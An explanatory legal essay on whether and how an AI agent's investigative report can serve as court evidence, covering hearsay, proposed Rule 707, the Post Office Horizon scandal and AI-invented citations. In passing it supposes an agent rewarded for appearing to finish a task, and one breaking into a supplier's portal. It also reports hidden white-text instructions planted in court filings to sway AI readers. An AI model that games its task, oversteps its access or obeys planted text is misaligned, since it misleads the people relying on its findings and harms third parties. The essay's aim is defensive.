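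In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico, and prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker on the American side. The federal appeals court reasoned that the marker would be hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand. But the program had placed it automatically from coordinates, so there was no person's statement to exclude. That left the question of whether the program was accurate, which falls under Rule 901(b)(9).

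An agent's report mixes human statements with machine output. The director or his accountant wrote an address on a form, a registry official entered it, and the agent copied it. The first two steps are human statements, and the company needs a hearsay exception for each. The exception for public records covers what the office itself recorded, but not necessarily the truth of what an outsider wrote on the form. If the director filled in the form himself and is a party to the case, the form is easier to use, because the rules don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when the other side offers it. The company should therefore bring the form to court and leave out the agent's summary of it.

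Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that excluding machines from the hearsay rule leaves a danger unaddressed. A human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, misremember or have misperceived the event. Machines have corresponding "black box dangers", Roth writes, because they can be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound. An agent can have all of these faults. Its training may have rewarded it for appearing to finish the task, its sentence about the photograph may be too vague to test, and it may have followed the wrong man.

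Two programs can also disagree about the same evidence. Before a 2016 murder trial in New York, two programs analysed DNA from under the victim's fingernails, and only one linked the defendant to the sample. The judge excluded the incriminating result because the state's laboratory had not done its own validation of that program, and later acquitted the defendant. A jury shown only the incriminating result would have had no way to question it.

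Roth's remedies include rules for how people design and operate such machines, access to the machine for the other side before trial, the right to show that a machine has given inconsistent results, warnings to the jury, and in some cases a requirement for supporting evidence. Access would matter most for an agent. The manager's expert could run the agent again with a stranger's name in place of the director's and see whether it still finds suspicious links. That would reveal more than questioning the employee who wrote the instruction. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth writes that the rules still don't give parties enough opportunity to examine evidence whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. She includes statements by people absent from court, so the problem is not unique to machines.

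Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection seems too quick, because nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and courts exclude what she said unless the circumstances make it trustworthy. The exceptions are a harder problem for Bellin because they developed around human behaviour, such as the assumption that people rarely lie to their doctors. A model has no comparable motive to be accurate, so judges would still have to look at how it was tested.

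### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's own solution is a new Rule 707. The version it published on 15 August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. This was meant to stop parties from avoiding the reliability test by not calling an expert. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

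The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice against, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments by the time the comment period closed on 16 February 2026.

Supporters of the proposed rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents thought a rule was premature. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Others feared that only rich parties could afford the experts. The Washington Legal Foundation supported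 the rule's aim but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that its text would let in more unreliable evidence. That seems plausible, because a rule that sets out how to use AI output without an expert may encourage parties to try.

The complaint about breadth was sound, and the committee later dropped the term. The Ohio murder trials that used Cybercheck's reports weaken the claim that no problem exists yet. But Rule 707 might not have changed those trials even if Ohio had adopted it, because a reliability rule does little for a defendant whose lawyer doesn't object.

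On 7 May 2026 the committee reviewed a new draft, which covers only artificial intelligence, and decided not to send it forward. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. It would also require advance notice to the other side. In the accompanying note, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show a low error rate.

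An agent's report on the supplier would probably fail such a test. Nobody has published the agent's error rate in such investigations, a second run may give different results, and the provider may withdraw the model before trial. Yet the draft would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human, so it might cover a face match but not an agent's statement that it found two identical addresses, which can be just as wrong.

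According to Bellin's abstract, the original proposal did not survive its comment period, but the committee didn't abandon the project. At the suggestion of Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above it, the committee invited specialists to its autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts reports that the panel on Rule 707 had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, while representatives of OpenAI and Meta discussed how hard it is to authenticate audio and video. The committee appeared split on the deepfake rule. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

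Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the revised text would need another round of public comment. It would then have to pass the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. A client whose case is coming up soon has to work with the existing rules.

Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how its developer trained it and the prompts they entered, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that existing rules can already cover such evidence, which is also the main objection in the United States.

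### The English presumption and the Post Office

In England, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so an opponent has to find a fault before the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required the party using a computer record in a criminal case to show that the machine had operated properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this burdensome and of little use, and Parliament voted in 1999 to repeal it.

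The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the person who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. One was Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010. Her defence had repeatedly asked for data that might reveal faults in the system.

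The presumption is easy to defend for a wristwatch, because anyone can compare it with another clock. Misra had no second copy of Horizon to compare it with, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England and Wales in 2024.

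The presumption was only one cause. It would have done far less harm if the Post Office had disclosed what it knew. But it let prosecutors rely on the software without first having to look for faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The specialists in Boston struggled with a similar distinction.

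A company that runs its own agent would be in the Post Office's position. It would hold the transcript, the logs and the list of failed searches, and the manager would have none of them. If the company uses the agent's findings to accuse him, it should offer him those records without waiting for a court order.

### The expert who asked ChatGPT for 0% fault

People who pass on a model's work can be cross-examined, and their instructions to the model may also become evidence. After an explosion at a Houston factory killed three people in 2020, the victims sued several companies, including the manufacturer 3M, whose technicians had checked safety equipment there. 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth as an expert witness on whether the technicians had met the proper standard. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, one of his prompts to ChatGPT was "Show how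 3M is 0% at fault".

The victims' lawyers discovered this in 14,000 pages that 3M's side produced the day before the engineer was due to answer questions under oath, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026). One of the lawyers searched the pages quickly with Claude and found a five-page list of sources that pointed to ChatGPT. The engineer then handed over at least 300 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT. He testified that AI had not written his report, and moments later that it had helped with "formatting and everything else". 3M dropped him from its list of witnesses, so the victims' lawyers called him themselves.

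He told the court that he had formed his opinion before he used ChatGPT. His lawyer says the same, and adds that the engineer had reviewed thousands of pages. The other side claims that AI wrote 80% or 90% of the report. But even if his account is true, the prompt was a serious mistake. ChatGPT would probably have written a defence of 3M whether or not the company was at fault, so its answer could add nothing to his opinion. The jury found 3M 30% responsible in a $61.5 million verdict, which the company plans to appeal. One of the victims' lawyers thinks the engineer's testimony influenced the result, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other evidence.

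In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut has ordered an expert to disclose her prompts, though nobody ordered the engineer to disclose his. The expert had used an AI program to select the documents she would work with. The judge reasoned that the selection was part of her method, which the other side may examine. The order is on hold while a higher judge reviews it.

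Suspicion alone is unlikely to persuade a court that an expert used AI. In another case, Apple argued that an expert must have used AI because her corrected report contained more dashes, and the court called this argument "unpersuasive".

The company should write its instruction to the agent as though the manager's lawyer will read it aloud in court. It would help to ask for evidence on both sides, because "Find proof that he is taking bribes" would give the manager good reason to argue that the agent found what it was told to find.

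### Invented court decisions

Lawyers have provided the most examples of unchecked AI output, because their opponents can look up every case they cite. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a public database of court proceedings in which someone relied on material that an AI model had invented. It listed 2,022 cases worldwide by 5 September 2026. CBS News reports more than 1,300 cases in the United States since 2023. Both totals include only cases in which someone noticed the invented material.

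The leading English judgment, from June 2025, dealt with two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a housing claim against a London council, a barrister cited five decisions that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the document that cited them, and the judges did not accept her explanation of where the cases came from. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities in the court papers did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools and other sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

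The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. They listed possible penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt of court proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. In *Al-Haroun* the client apologised and took responsibility, but the judges held that the solicitor could not pass his duty to the client. The company's lawyer will therefore have to check the agent's findings again, and the company can save on fees by giving the lawyer the sources along with the report.

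American courts and legislatures are now writing this duty down. *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court with a rule on AI in court filings, which requires a human to review every submission. A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires lawyers to verify each citation personally. *AI in Litigation*, by Medeiros and Ross, also describes the risk of hidden instructions. In a Connecticut case in August 2026, a man representing himself had hidden white text on a white background in his filings to make AI systems favour him. The court took away his right to file electronically. A supplier could hide similar instructions in a document that the company's agent is likely to read.

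### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

A person who sends out false information usually can't escape liability by blaming the software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia said this argument suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument remarkable. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

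A small-claims tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, so the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary and courts elsewhere could easily follow it. The case concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. When software acts, contract law often holds the company responsible too. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If the company's agent orders the wrong filing, the company will probably owe the fee.

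Mistakes are harder to deal with, because the legal outcome often depends on what a party knew, and a program may not know anything. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because of the mistake. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the state of mind of the person who had programmed the trading software, found that this person had not known of any mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules but is much less helpful for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody may have had those steps in mind.

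A California statute in force since 1 January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that others share the blame. A negligence case would therefore depend on how carefully the client had set up and supervised the agent. A company that let its agent read only public pages would be in a better position than one that gave it every employee's password.

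That question would become urgent if the agent broke into the supplier's customer portal. American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, and a client who never wanted a break-in may have lacked that intent. It is unclear how courts will treat a client who wrote "whatever it takes" and didn't ask what that involved. The supplier could also sue for its losses.

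The company's greatest legal risk is a claim by the manager. If it tells others that he took bribes and this is false, he may sue for defamation. Employers usually have some protection for statements made in good faith to people who need to know, but they can lose it if they ignore obvious doubts or spread the accusation more widely. If the company dismisses him in England, an employment tribunal would consider whether it honestly believed he had a hidden interest, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The company would not have to prove that he had one, but an agent's unchecked report would be weak evidence that it had met this test.

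The company may try to recover its losses from the AI provider, but standard contracts tend to disclaim any guarantee that the output is accurate and to limit what the provider has to pay. New European rules on defective products treat software as a product from December 2026. They let individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a company that lost money on a false report. A client that wants the agent's supplier to share this risk has to negotiate that before the work begins.

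### The file for the supplier case

A witness can testify only to what she knows herself. An employee who has only read the agent's report can tell the court what it said, but the manager's lawyer will attack exactly that. The company should therefore choose one person to repeat the important checks, and should keep a file she can use to explain each one a year or two later.

| Finding | What to keep | What the witness can say |
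|---|---|---|
| Shared address | Certified copies of both register entries, the original forms, and the record that confirms the manager's date of birth | She compared the addresses, the dates and the dates of birth |
| Same username | Copies of both profiles with the date, web address and hash, and the details that identify each owner | She saw these details on the profiles; the website may have to confirm who opened the accounts |
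| Photograph | The original file, where it was posted, and the name of the photographer or a guest | She recognises the manager; the photographer can say when and where it was taken |
| Request for the filing | The registry's confirmation and the filing itself | She saw the request on the registry's list |
| No other links | Every search, every failed step, and the filings she read herself | She made these searches and found nothing in these documents |

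Certified copies are worth their small fee because Rule 902 accepts them as genuine without a witness. The last row needs more care. Rule 803(10) allows testimony that a "diligent search" failed to find a public record, and the manager's lawyer will ask what made this search diligent. The witness can describe the 30 filings she opened but can't vouch for the other 270, which only the agent reported reading.

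The file should also contain the exact instruction and all later questions to the agent, the name and version of the model, the dates, the full transcript with the subagents' records, the runtime's log, and any signed receipts. Documents should stay in their original format because hidden text can disappear in a printout. The witness should add a short signed note of each check the same day, including who else was present and what she had already been told about the case.

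Runs that found nothing, or that pointed to someone else, belong in the file as well. Once a lawsuit is likely, a party must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for deleting any. The company may hope to keep some of this material confidential by having its lawyer direct the investigation. It should take legal advice on that before the agent starts, because American courts are split on whether conversations with AI are protected from disclosure.

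Before anyone confronts the manager, the lawyer should ask the witness to prove each finding from the file without looking at the agent's report. If she can only say that the agent attributed the second account to the director, the company should remove the username from the accusation.
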